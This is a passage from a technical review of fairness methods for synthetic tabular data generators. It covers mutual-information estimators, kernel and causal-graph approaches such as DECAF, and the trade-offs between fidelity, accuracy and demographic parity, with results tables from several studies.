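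A poor score proves much less. A table can have so many possible records that a sample almost never contains the same one twice. In one version of such a table, S is independent of the record. In another, a coin toss has fixed S in advance for each possible record, so the record determines S completely. As long as no record repeats, samples from the two versions look the same, so no test that relies on samples alone can certify that mutual information is low. A neural generator is unlikely to produce anything so irregular, but trusting a poor score still means assuming that the classifier could have learned whatever pattern is there. Gupta and colleagues' scaling experiment shows that this assumption can fail even for simple patterns, so a sensible check tries several kinds of classifier and several ways of preparing the data.

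The choice of columns for the leakage test also matters. Bt-GAN's test used only labels and predictions, so it could not detect proxies among the features. Even a test on all the features can mislead if the generator assigns S at random, as NaïveFairGAN-I does, because the classifier then fails to predict S even though the proxies remain. For this reason, *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* adds a second test. A classifier infers each generated record's group from the other columns, a clustering algorithm sorts the records into two clusters, and the score measures how evenly the inferred groups are spread across the clusters.

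### CLUB, a conditional upper bound

Cheng and colleagues replace the lower bound with an upper one:

CLUB = E_joint[log p(s|w)] − E_product[log p(s|w)]

Here p(s|w) is the true probability of attribute value s given record w. The expression would equal the mutual information if its second term were the average of log p(s). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the average of log p(s|w) over all records can't exceed log p(s). CLUB therefore never subtracts too much, and its result is never below the true value.

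The true p(s|w) is unknown, so CLUB has to approximate it with a network q(s|w). Cheng and colleagues prove that CLUB is still an upper bound with this approximation if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the real pairs as to the shuffled ones. Otherwise, CLUB's error is smaller than the average divergence between the true p(s|w) and q.

In the example of two equal groups with favourable-outcome rates of 30% and 11%, the true mutual information is 0.029 nats, and CLUB with the exact probabilities gives 0.059. If the network's log-odds are half their correct size, CLUB gives 0.030, which is still just above the true value. At a quarter of the correct size it gives 0.015, and if the network's output doesn't depend on the record it gives zero. CLUB can therefore miss information when the generator changes faster than q can learn, much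 as MINE can. The divergence that limits CLUB's error is exactly the gap between an adversary's bound and the true mutual information, so it is just as hard to determine as that gap.

CLUB does have practical advantages. Its minibatch gradients are unbiased for a given q because it doesn't take the logarithm of a batch average, and it is exactly zero when the two variables are independent, whatever q is. Cheng and colleagues report that it minimised mutual information better than earlier estimators, including in experiments on adapting a model to a new kind of data.

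### Contrastive bounds

Gupta and colleagues take a different route to an upper bound. Their method, Fair Contrastive Representation Learner (FCRL), converts each real record X into a short, noisy representation Z. Because Z depends on S only through X:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S)

They bound the first term from above, using the divergence between each record's distribution of Z and a standard Gaussian. They bound the second from below with a contrastive estimate, in which a network must pick a given record's representation from M candidates in the same group. The difference between these bounds is an upper bound on I(Z;S) however poor the network is, so poor training makes the estimate too high rather than too low.

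The contrastive estimate can't exceed log M, so the upper bound becomes very loose if the representation holds much more information than that about individual records. The difficulty of measuring large amounts of information is harmless for I(W;S) itself, but it matters here because I(Z;X|S) can be large.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the method worked better when they doubled the weight of the contrastive term, and they used that setting in their main experiments. With the doubled weight, the quantity they minimise is no longer an upper bound on I(Z;S). Their theorem still links the true mutual information to the parity gap, but a low training loss no longer guarantees that the mutual information is low.

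The results were still strong. Gupta and colleagues trained each method at many settings and plotted accuracy against the worst parity gap over five runs. They scored each method's whole range of trade-offs from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The protected attribute was sex in the Adult dataset and age, split into nine bands, in the Heritage Health insurance records.

| Method | Approach | Adult | Heritage Health |
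|---|---|---|---|
| FCRL | Contrastive bound | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| MIFR | Information bound and adversary | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| CVIB | Information bound with reconstruction | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | Adversary | 0.155 | Not applicable |
| MaxEnt-ARL | Adversary | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Adversary | 0.087 | 0.156 |

FCRL can't be applied directly to a GAN because its formula requires a representation computed from a real record, and a GAN's generator starts from noise. FCRL would fit more naturally into a method that first compresses real records and then trains a generator on the result.

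### Le Cam divergence

Um and Suh (2023), in *A Fair Generative Model Using Le Cam Divergence*, add a penalty for the distance between generated samples and a small reference set in which the groups are equally common. For distributions P and Q, the Le Cam divergence is:

LC(P, Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

A second discriminator estimates the divergence by comparing generated samples with the reference set. The samples don't need group labels, and earlier work had found that a weighted form of this divergence works well on small datasets.

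Um and Suh trained their model, which uses a Le Cam penalty, on 67,507 celebrity faces, 90% of them female, with a balanced reference set a tenth of that size. Their fairness scores correspond to about 53% women among the generated faces, compared with 57% for an earlier method that reweights the training images and 89% for an ordinary GAN. The male faces were also much more realistic than the earlier method's. When the reference set was only 1% the size of the training data, the share of women was about 60% with the Le Cam penalty and 74% with the earlier method. With the larger reference set, a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave about 56% women and less realistic faces than the Le Cam penalty.

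This penalty solves a different problem from MINE. The rest of the record can still depend on sex when there are equal numbers of men and women, and balancing the groups can even raise the mutual information. If a disadvantaged group grows from 10% to 50% of the records while its favourable-outcome rate stays at 11% and the other group's stays at 30%, I(W;S) rises from 0.009 to 0.029 nats.

A developer could instead use the Le Cam divergence between the two groups' generated records. The parity gap could then be no larger than √(LC/2), so guaranteeing a gap under one percentage point would require a divergence below 0.0002. But the estimate would again depend on a discriminator's ability to tell the groups apart, so the generator could still learn to produce differences that the discriminator misses.

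### Measures that need no second network

Distance correlation and kernel methods compute dependence directly from a batch of data. They don't train a statistics network or adversary, so the generator can't lower the penalty by changing faster than such a network can learn.

Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and Heintz (2023), in *Fair Latent Deep Generative Models (FLDGMs)*, use distance correlation to clean the data before any generator is trained. An autoencoder compresses each record into a latent vector z, with a loss that rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises dependence between z and S. They write the penalty as:

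V²(z,s) = ∫∫ |p(z,s) − p(z)p(s)|² dz ds

The standard definition compares weighted characteristic functions instead of densities, but both versions are zero exactly when z and S are independent. A GAN or diffusion model then learns to generate new latent vectors, and the decoder turns them into records. Because the two stages are separate, the fairness penalty can't destabilise the generator's training.

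On the Adult dataset, the parity gap fell from 18.0 points with real data to 0.1 or less, while AUROC fell from 0.807 to between 0.762 and 0.795. A separate classifier could identify a person's sex from a downstream model's predictions 50.0% to 53.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a model trained on real data.

The design has a gap at the last step, however, because the decoder receives S along with the latent vector. The decoder is trained to reconstruct real records from a vector with little information about S, which pushes it to use S to restore what the encoder removed. Even if the latent vectors were perfectly independent of S, the finished records could still contain the original proxies. The leakage test wouldn't detect this, since it used only labels and predictions.

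FLIP, the generator introduced in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, starts from a kernel measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. For a batch of n records:

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K holds the similarity between every pair of records, L holds the similarity between their attribute values, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when people with similar records tend to have similar attribute values. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian one, the exact value is zero only when the records and the attribute are independent. Unlike a small mutual information, a small value doesn't cap the parity gap, because a kernel can smooth over fine detail that a sharp decision rule could use.

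FLIP uses a normalised version of this quantity, centred kernel alignment, but applies it to the network's activations in the two groups rather than to records and S. It compares how the activations vary together in one group with how they vary together in the other, and trains the network to make the two patterns alike. Matching these patterns is a weaker condition than independence. If every activation were twice as large in one group as in the other, the alignment score would be a perfect 1, yet the groups would be easy to tell apart. A second loss term limits how far the fairness training can move the representation from its starting state.

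FLIP also provides differential privacy by adding noise to the gradients during training, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the generator. Its developers compared it with other generators, including FLDGM and TabFairGAN, on four census datasets with sex as the protected attribute. The figures are average changes relative to real data, and higher is better in every column.

| Generator | Error in predicting sex | Balance of inferred groups | AUROC of downstream model |
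|---|---|---|---|
| TabFairGAN | +7% | −9% | −5% |
| FLDGM | +49% | −66% | −31% |
| FLIP without privacy | +67% | +27% | −10% |
| FLIP with privacy | +68% | +21% | −10% |

FLIP made sex harder to predict than the other generators did, and adding privacy at this setting reduced its performance only slightly. Because the figures are relative, they don't show how close the classifier came to random guessing. FLDGM did well on the first test and badly on the second, which suggests that its records still contained proxies for sex but the sex column was no longer connected to them. The FLIP paper also reports a failure to reproduce FLDGM's published results.

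## The case for removing only some links to the attribute

Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men. If a generator made every part of a patient's record independent of sex, men and women in its data would have breast cancer equally often. A model trained on those records would overestimate the risk for men and underestimate it for women. A more accurate estimate of mutual information wouldn't help, because the error comes from requiring full independence from sex.

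### When the difference is real

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing all information about a person's group can create new bias. They study classifiers' internal representations, but the same arithmetic applies to generated records.

Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 11% of another. If a test has to flag the same share of both groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 19 points, the difference between the true rates. For example, a test that flags 20.5% of each group misses almost a third of the patients in the first group, even if everyone it flags there is sick. In the second group, it flags at least 9.5 healthy people per 100 people tested.

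Parikh and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with classifiers subject to one of two constraints. Full independence requires the representation to be independent of the group. Conditional independence requires this only among people with the same true outcome, which is enough to guarantee equalized odds. The equalized-odds gap measures how far true and false positive rates differ between groups.

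| Dataset and constraint | AUROC | Parity gap (points) | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 0.89 | 40 | 28 |
| Adult, full independence | 0.79 | 4 | 40 |
| Adult, conditional independence | 0.86 | 17 | 8 |
| Dutch census, none | 0.90 | 30 | 5 |
| Dutch census, full independence | 0.71 | 1 | 31 |
| Dutch census, conditional independence | 0.89 | 27 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime, none | 0.85 | 43 | 20 |
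| Communities and Crime, full independence | 0.67 | 5 | 28 |
| Communities and Crime, conditional independence | 0.85 | 40 | 28 |

Full independence nearly closed the parity gap but widened the equalized-odds gap on all three datasets. Conditional independence reduced accuracy much less, although it did not improve equalized odds on Communities and Crime.

Conditional independence can also hide useful differences. If the sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, making sick patients look alike across groups hides that difference in severity. Conditional independence also generally rules out calibration by group when outcome rates differ between groups. Under calibration by group, a risk score of 20% means a 20% risk in every group.

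### When the recorded difference is unfair

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) objects to treating recorded outcomes as the truth. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school-leaving grades. It based each school's grades on the school's past results, which capped the grades of strong students at historically weak schools. The algorithm reproduced past results as intended, and minority students lost out disproportionately.

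They call a fairness measure "bias-preserving" if a classifier that perfectly reproduces the recorded labels always satisfies it. They classify 20 measures from a 2018 review, and 13 are bias-preserving, including equalized odds. If managers hired men over better-qualified women, a model that copies those decisions exactly has no errors when scored against them, so its error rates are equal for men and women and it satisfies equalized odds. Statistical parity is "bias-transforming", the term in Bt-GAN's name, because such a model can fail it.

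Wachter and colleagues argue that European non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality, so they recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people. They also warn against applying parity blindly. A bank that equalises loan approvals could lend to people who can't repay because past discrimination has kept their salaries low. The resulting bankruptcies would worsen the inequality.

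Both arguments depend on why the recorded rates differ, and the table alone often can't show why. A low recorded rate of a disease could mean that few people in the group have it or that doctors often miss it. Parikh and colleagues mention that new diagnostic criteria can raise one group's recorded rate just by fitting that group better. The difference in breast cancer rates has a clear biological explanation, but preserving differences in pain treatment or loan approvals could perpetuate mistreatment.

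### Conditional mutual information

A designer can keep the links that seem legitimate by penalising conditional mutual information instead:

I(Y;S|R) = Σ p(r) · I(Y;S | R = r)

R stands for the admissible features, which the designer considers legitimate reasons for outcomes to differ. The formula measures how much the outcome reveals about S among records with the same R, then averages over the values of R. A value of zero means that S and the outcome are independent once R is known, a condition called conditional statistical parity.

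University admissions are the standard example. Suppose one department admits 60% of applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men apply to the first department and 80% of women apply to the second, the overall admission rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the mutual information between admission Y and sex S, I(Y;S), is 0.030 nats, but I(Y;S|R) is zero when R is the department. An ordinary penalty would push the model to remove the 24-point gap, while a conditional one would not. Whether the gap should remain depends on why more women apply to the more selective department.

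Equalized odds has the same form, I(Ŷ;S|Y) = 0, with the true outcome Y in place of R. A perfect test for the disease above meets this condition, although its results carry 0.029 nats of information about the group when the groups are equal in size. But generated records have no separate true outcome, so conditional statistical parity is a more natural target for a generator's penalty than equalized odds.

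MINE could estimate the conditional mutual information I(Y;S|R) as the difference I((Y,R);S) − I(R;S). However, its estimate of each term can be too low by an unknown amount, so the difference could be too high or too low.

### A GAN with three discriminators

Ahuja, Sattigeri and colleagues (2021), in *Conditionally Independent Data Generation*, enforce conditional independence by comparing generated outcomes with random ones:

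1. The generator produces records containing S, R and Y.
2. A copy of each record keeps S and R but replaces Y with a random value, such as a coin toss for a yes-or-no outcome.
3. One discriminator distinguishes the originals from the copies using S, R and Y.
4. Another does the same using only R and Y.

If S reveals nothing more about Y once R is known, S doesn't help a discriminator recognise the originals. Ahuja and colleagues prove that an ideal discriminator that uses S and one that doesn't then measure the same divergence, and that otherwise the one that uses S measures a larger divergence. The coin toss doesn't have to resemble the real outcomes, so long as it can produce every possible value. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the difference between the two measurements would be exactly I(Y;S|R).

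A third discriminator compares generated records with real ones, as in any GAN. The generator minimises:

L₁ + γ · (L₂ − L₃)²

L₁ is the ordinary GAN loss, L₂ and L₃ are the losses of the discriminators with and without S, and γ is the penalty weight. As with MINE, the penalty can miss dependence if the networks are poorly trained. Squaring the difference between L₂ and L₃ also makes the penalty weak near independence. When the dependence is small, this difference already shrinks with the square of the dependence, so halving the dependence cuts the penalty to about a sixteenth.

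The experiments used a simpler version, in which S and R came from real records and the generator produced only the outcome. This made the generator a classifier, so the results don't show how well the method generates whole records. On Adult, with years of education as the admissible feature, the largest gap between men and women at any education level was 38.2 points without the penalty. At γ = 1,000, the gap shrank by 23.7 points and accuracy fell from 82.6% by 3.0 points.

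With R replaced by the true outcome, the same design enforced equalized odds. At γ = 10, the average difference in error rates between men and women fell from 6.0 to 2.2 points, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. An adversarial method became less fair as its penalty increased, but the two implementations also differed in other ways.

### Counting instead of training an estimator

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use mutual information to express several fairness notions for classifiers. In each case, the quantity on the right should be zero:

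| Fairness notion | Information about S |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | In the prediction |
| Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) | In the prediction, among people whose true outcome is favourable |
| Predictive equality (equal false positive rates) | In the prediction, among people whose true outcome is unfavourable |
| Equalized odds | A weighted sum of the equal-opportunity and predictive-equality quantities |
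| Accuracy equality | In whether the prediction is correct |

MIFair adds the chosen quantity to the classifier's loss. To estimate it, MIFair averages the predicted probabilities within each group in a batch and puts those averages into the mutual information formula. Monnier and colleagues chose this over MINE to save computation and to avoid the underestimates and instability that lower bounds can cause.

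Counting works here because predictions and groups have few possible values. The same approach could work for a generator's outcome column, and for I(Y;S|R) if R had only a few values, but not for whole records.

Monnier and colleagues tested the method on eight groups in Adult, defined by sex, race and relationship status. It worked less well for equal opportunity, which uses only the high earners, about a quarter of the data. When they penalised differences in accuracy, the parity gaps barely improved and some differences in true positive rates grew.

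In a separate comparison with 20 groups, a strong parity penalty reduced the mutual information by 84%, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.8%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate, so the classifier lost most of its advantage over that rule.

### DECAF's causal graph

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) removes chosen links without estimating mutual information. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each column to the columns it directly influences. Each column has its own small generator, which receives random noise and the values of that column's direct causes. DECAF generates the columns in causal order, so in a table where race influences postcode and postcode influences loan approval, it generates race first and approval last. A discriminator evaluates the complete record.

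DECAF first learns to reproduce the data, including its bias, then cuts links when it generates the records. To cut the link from postcode to approval, it gives the approval generator a substitute postcode, usually drawn at random from the overall distribution. The finished record keeps its original postcode, which no longer affects approval.

The substitute can also be a fixed value. If a lender unfairly turned down applicants from one ethnic group, random substitutes spread those refusals across everyone, while a fixed substitute treats every applicant as a member of the favoured group. In a test with artificial bias of this kind, both methods removed the direct effect of ethnicity, but the fixed value produced more realistic data.

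Van Breugel and colleagues translate three definitions of fairness into cuts:

| Definition | Links to cut |
|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | The direct link between S and Y |
| Demographic parity | Links between Y and S, and between Y and any feature associated with S |
| Conditional fairness | The same as for parity, except links to admissible features and to features unrelated to S once the admissible ones are known |

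Unawareness also requires cutting a link at any feature that both S and Y influence, because a predictor could combine that feature with S to infer Y. Since DECAF cuts links when it generates data, one trained model can produce a different dataset for each definition of fairness. DECAF can't enforce equalized odds, which depends on the errors of a model that someone else trains later.

### DECAF's guarantee

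DECAF removes only some links to the protected attribute, so it doesn't require I(W;S) = 0. In its parity version, postcode can still reveal race, but neither helps to predict loan approval. This allows a guarantee about real people, which independence within the generated data doesn't provide.

The best possible predictor trained on the generated data uses only features that help predict Y in that data. If those features are unconnected to S in the real causal graph, its predictions for real people are also independent of S. For conditional fairness, the same holds given the admissible features.

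The guarantee holds only if the assumed graph describes real people correctly and the downstream model learns the best predictor. A model trained on limited data could still pick up a chance link between postcode and approval.

### Results on Adult

Van Breugel and colleagues trained a small neural network on each version of the Adult dataset to predict income, with sex as the protected attribute. They took the causal graph from earlier research and treated occupation, working hours, type of employer and education as admissible. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when only the person's recorded sex changes.

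| Training data | AUROC | Direct effect of sex (points) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.807 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.9 | 9.7 |

Conditional fairness removed about four-fifths of the gap with a small loss in AUROC. Removing the rest reduced AUROC much more, because the cuts made for parity also disconnected income from education, occupation and working hours.

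Van Breugel and colleagues argue that deleting the sex column before training is worse than cutting its links, because deletion can strengthen the remaining proxies. The results on Adult give this argument little support. With the column deleted, DECAF had a parity gap of 4.4 points and an AUROC of 0.769, both slightly better than with the unawareness cuts, though its records were less realistic.

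In a second experiment, van Breugel and colleagues deliberately made the recorded outcomes unfair. They took a small set of credit applications and changed decisions for members of one ethnic group to rejections. They then measured how well models trained on synthetic versions of this data predicted the original decisions for that group. AUROC was 0.713 for DECAF without cuts and 0.875 with the parity cuts. Removing bias can therefore improve accuracy when the labels are wrong and the graph identifies the cause.

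### When the graph is wrong

Someone has to supply the causal graph or infer it from the data. For unawareness and parity, some arrows can point the wrong way, but the graph must correctly show which features are connected to S. If it omits a real connection between race and postcode, the parity cuts will leave postcode's influence on the loan in place.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on the credit data with wrong graphs, which they made by randomly removing, adding or reversing links. Removing links made the records less realistic, but DECAF still reduced the bias. It also did so when they hid the education column to imitate an unmeasured common cause. But these tests were fairly easy, because the original graph had only one indirect route from ethnicity to approval and they didn't allow added links to create new ones.

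### The same cuts in other generators

Golob and colleagues tested whether DECAF's cuts work outside its original GAN. They tried ten generators, including other GANs, diffusion models and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that predicts each column from its causes. Others were marginals-based generators, which reproduce counts for selected pairs of columns. These have no causal arrows to cut, so the program excludes forbidden pairs before training. All the gaps below are for models trained on synthetic versions of Adult and tested on real people's records.

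| Type of generator | Gap with no cuts (points) | Gap with conditional fairness | Gap with parity | AUROC with no cuts | AUROC with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 21.0 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.794 | 0.640 |
| Causal GANs | 16.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.770 | 0.535 |
| Causal diffusion | 15.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.805 | 0.493 |
| Causal TabPFN | 20.0 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 0.846 | 0.489 |

The cuts narrowed the gap in every type of generator, so DECAF's method doesn't depend on a GAN. But with the parity cuts, models trained on diffusion or TabPFN data did no better than guessing, which scores 0.5, and a model that has learned nothing about income is unlikely to favour either group.

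To test how much of the fairness gain could come from making the data less informative, Golob and colleagues scrambled outcome labels until the downstream model lost as much AUROC as it had from the cuts. In a larger study of 11 datasets, scrambling alone narrowed the gap 98% as much as the parity cuts did with TabPFN, and 96% as much with diffusion. For conditional fairness, the figures were 82% and 75%. Lost information could therefore explain most of the apparent fairness gain, especially under parity.

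The gaps didn't reach zero either, and on COMPAS the parity cuts left gaps of 10 to 17 points. One possible reason is that Golob and colleagues drew their causal graphs by hand and may have missed some links. Another is that their parity cuts block only causal routes from S to the outcome. If race and age are correlated without either causing the other, age can still carry information about race into the predictions. Van Breugel and colleagues' parity rule would cut that link too.

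Removing only direct links also gave different results in the two studies. In the original DECAF experiment, removing the link between sex and income reduced the gap by 14 points. In Golob and colleagues' tests on Adult, removing the direct links reduced it by only 0 to 2 points on average. Golob and colleagues used different graphs and sometimes also protected race and national origin, which could explain the difference. A developer can't assume that removing the same links will have the same effect under another graph.

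### Equal fidelity for every group

In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) assume that the real data are sound and reject the idea that a generator should learn an altered distribution. They ask instead whether the generator copies the real data equally well for every group. They compare how much usefulness each group loses when synthetic data replace real data, and define a generator as fair if the losses differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

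A perfect copy meets this standard, even if it reproduces an unfair lender's decisions. Andrey and colleagues say that anyone who wants demographic parity should use a suitable algorithm when training the downstream model. This keeps the data accurate for other uses, but it relies on every later user to correct the bias. Golob and colleagues prefer to cut links in the generator because the change then stays with the published table.

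Real generators often fail the equal-fidelity standard. A small group provides fewer examples to learn from, and a simple model may fit one group's patterns but miss more complicated ones in another. Noise added for privacy can also obscure a small group's data.

Andrey and colleagues measured these effects on about 490,000 US census records, with roughly ten white people for every Black person. They compared pairs of columns in the real and synthetic data on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. Without privacy noise, AIM, a marginals-based generator, had an average error of 3.2 for white men and 3.5 for white women, but 12.0 for Black men and 11.2 for Black women. Training a separate model for each group reduced the errors to between 1.6 and 3.2.

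More faithful data didn't always produce better predictions. With another generator, GreedyBayes, separate models made Black men's records much more realistic, but income predictions for Black men then lost 0.083 in AUROC compared with training on real data, up from 0.061. The study included no GANs, so these effects could differ in size in a model like Bt-GAN.

Full independence can conflict with equal fidelity. Suppose the group with the 11% disease rate makes up a tenth of the patients, and the generator gives both groups the overall rate of about 28%. The large group's rate changes by only 2 points, but the small group's rises by 17, so its members appear to have the disease two and a half times as often as they do.

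## How much fidelity and accuracy must be given up

The minimum fidelity lost by removing links to a protected attribute can be calculated. Imperfect training adds a further loss, which varies widely between generators.

### The smallest possible change to the data

Let p(w,s) be the real distribution of records and attribute values. If a generator's records are independent of S, its distribution has the form q(w)r(s). The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real distribution from this one splits into three parts:

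KL( p(w,s) ‖ q(w)r(s) ) = I(W;S) + KL( p(w) ‖ q(w) ) + KL( p(s) ‖ r(s) )

None of the parts can be negative. The first depends only on the real data, and the other two are zero when q and r equal the real marginals. The closest independent distribution is therefore the product of the real marginals, and its distance from the data equals the real data's I(W;S). *Factorized Mutual Information Maximization* (Merkh and Montúfar, 2019) states this standard result for any number of variables. A GAN's loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, so the best independent distribution under that loss can differ somewhat.

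In the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. For two equal-sized groups with those rates, a distribution in which income is independent of sex must diverge from the real one by at least 0.030 nats. At that minimum, a typical real record is 97% as probable under the cleaned distribution as under the real one. Making the whole record independent of sex requires a much larger change. Xu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict sex from the other features, and its balanced error of 0.154 implies a divergence of at least 0.26 nats for equal-sized groups. A typical real record is then at most 77% as probable under the cleaned distribution as under the real one.

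Leaving every record unchanged and reassigning the protected attribute S at random achieves full independence with the least loss of fidelity. NaïveFairGAN-I does this, but it barely narrows the gap in predictions for real people. A useful method therefore has to change the records themselves, and if it also achieves full independence, it loses more fidelity than random reassignment does. FairGAN's data was closer in Euclidean distance to the real joint distribution than NaïveFairGAN-I's, but it kept some of the dependence on sex.

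Full independence also forces impossible combinations of values. The Adult dataset has a relationship column whose values include "husband" and "wife". If that column is independent of sex, women are labeled "husband" at the same rate as men. The generator can avoid this only by producing no husbands or wives.

### The smallest possible number of errors

Prediction error has a similar lower bound. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that when predictions satisfy statistical parity, the error rates for two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' real outcome rates. The earlier disease example follows from this rule.

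The proof is short. If 31% of a group have the outcome and a model predicts it for 20%, the model must be wrong about at least 11% of the group. Each group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its real rate and its predicted rate. Parity requires the same predicted rate for both groups, and the distances from any single number to the two real rates add up to at least the difference between them. If the model has a parity gap, the minimum falls by the size of that gap:

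error in group A + error in group B ≥ difference in real rates − parity gap

On Adult, the shares of men and women with high incomes differ by 19.7 points, so parity requires an error rate of at least 9.85% for men or for women. The minimum overall error is lower because women make up a third of the data. A model could classify every man correctly and reach parity by predicting a high income for 31% of women. It would be wrong about 19.7% of women but only 6.4% of people overall.

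Zhao and Gordon also trained classifiers on Adult with an adversary that tried to recover sex from the network's internal features. The fourth column below gives the result of their formula for each measured gap.

| Adversary's weight | Parity gap (points) | Sum of the two error rates | Minimum sum for that gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5% | 0.8% | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 27.8% | 0.7% | 15.9% |
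| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6% | 8.4% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5% | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Narrowing the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points raised overall error by only 0.9 points. The ordinary classifier already made more errors than parity requires, so most of the change could come from making different errors instead of additional ones. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by less than half a point but added 3.5 points of error, an increase the theorem doesn't explain.

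The theorem treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If those outcomes reflect discrimination, some predictions counted as errors are actually corrections. In the credit test, for example, the cuts DECAF made to achieve parity improved predictions of the original decisions.

### Whether a gap near zero can cost almost nothing

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues report that Bt-GAN has a parity gap of 0.1 points on Adult, with a precision of 0.898 and a recall of 0.900, compared with 0.902 and 0.921 for the real data. Whether this result is possible depends on how they defined precision and recall and which data they used to calculate them, but they report neither.

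Bt-GAN's scores cannot describe how well a model identifies real people with high incomes. About a quarter of people in Adult have high incomes, so under that reading the scores would imply an overall error of about 5%, but a gap of 0.1 points requires an error of at least 6.4%. The scores for real data would also imply an accuracy of about 96%, while Zhao and Gordon's ordinary classifier reached 84%.

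If the scores instead measure how well a model identifies people with low incomes, they imply an error of about 15%. This is compatible with the theorem, and accuracy would be less than two points lower than with real data. The result would also be possible if the test used synthetic people, because a generator can give men and women the same outcome rate, and a perfect predictor then satisfies parity.

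The most likely explanation is that precision and recall measure how realistic and varied the synthetic records are. The original DECAF experiment used them this way, and its scores are identical to those listed for DECAF in Bt-GAN's comparison, including the standard deviations. If Bt-GAN's scores have the same meaning, they don't show how well a downstream model predicts income. Reassigning sex at random could also produce high scores and a tiny gap in the data, because it changes at most one column of each record.

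Bt-GAN's small losses of accuracy on hospital records are easier to reconcile with the theorem. If death rates differed by 5 percentage points and the smaller group made up a tenth of patients, parity would require an overall error rate of only half a percentage point. However, all of that error could fall on the smaller group, giving it an error rate of 5%.

### Costs that better training could avoid

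A fairness penalty gives the generator a gradient that conflicts with the discriminator's. If the discriminator receives the protected attribute S as input, it learns to recognise fakes by the missing link between S and the outcome, so its gradient pushes the generator to restore the link while the penalty pushes the generator to remove it. The discriminator's signal about other flaws, such as implausible ages, gets mixed up with this conflict. Withholding S from the discriminator removes much of the conflict, but the generator can then make S random, as in NaïveFairGAN-II.

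Mode collapse is another risk, because identical records reveal nothing about S and so satisfy the penalty perfectly. Only the GAN loss discourages this, and it has less influence as the penalty weight rises. FairGAN's beta-recall of 0.21 on the hospital data, less than half of HealthGAN's, is consistent with partial collapse.

GANs are especially likely to leave out small groups. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues point out that techniques for improving a GAN's overall coverage often miss very small groups because they don't target them specifically. In their hospital experiment, HealthGAN and Bt-GAN-minus generated too few stays in the surgical and cardiac surgery units and too many in the coronary care unit. Every model produced the right proportions of men and women, but some combinations of sex, age and survival were still over- or under-represented.

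The penalty weight is also hard to set in advance. Bt-GAN's accuracy dropped severely at α = 1, while FairGAN lost only 1.4 points at λ = 1, a penalty nominally twice as strong for groups of equal size. The two experiments used different data and architectures, so a weight that works in one GAN may be unsuitable in another.

### What fidelity scores measure

Most fidelity scores compare each record with its nearest neighbours:

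| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of synthetic records that lie close to a real one |
| Recall | Share of real records that lie close to a synthetic one |
| Density | How many real records' neighbourhoods contain a given synthetic record |
| Coverage | Share of real records with a synthetic record in their neighbourhood |
| Detection score | How well a classifier can tell real records from synthetic ones |
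| Column scores | How closely each column's distribution matches the real one |

Recall defines "close" by the spacing of the synthetic records, while coverage uses the spacing of the real ones. The alpha-precision and beta-recall scores in Bt-GAN's hospital experiment refine precision and recall.

Fidelity and diversity scores can miss serious problems. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) warns that a few synthetic records can cover a dense region of real data, and adding more there may not raise the coverage score. A generator could therefore produce far too few members of a group and still get a high score. *Position* (2025), a broader evaluation of such metrics, found that all of them failed many basic checks and that many didn't reliably measure even the property they were designed for.

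Column scores don't measure the relationships between columns. Shuffling S among the records wouldn't change these scores, because every column would keep the same distribution. *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of TabFairGAN, a GAN with a parity penalty. Its categorical columns scored 0.96 out of 1, but a classifier distinguished its records from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

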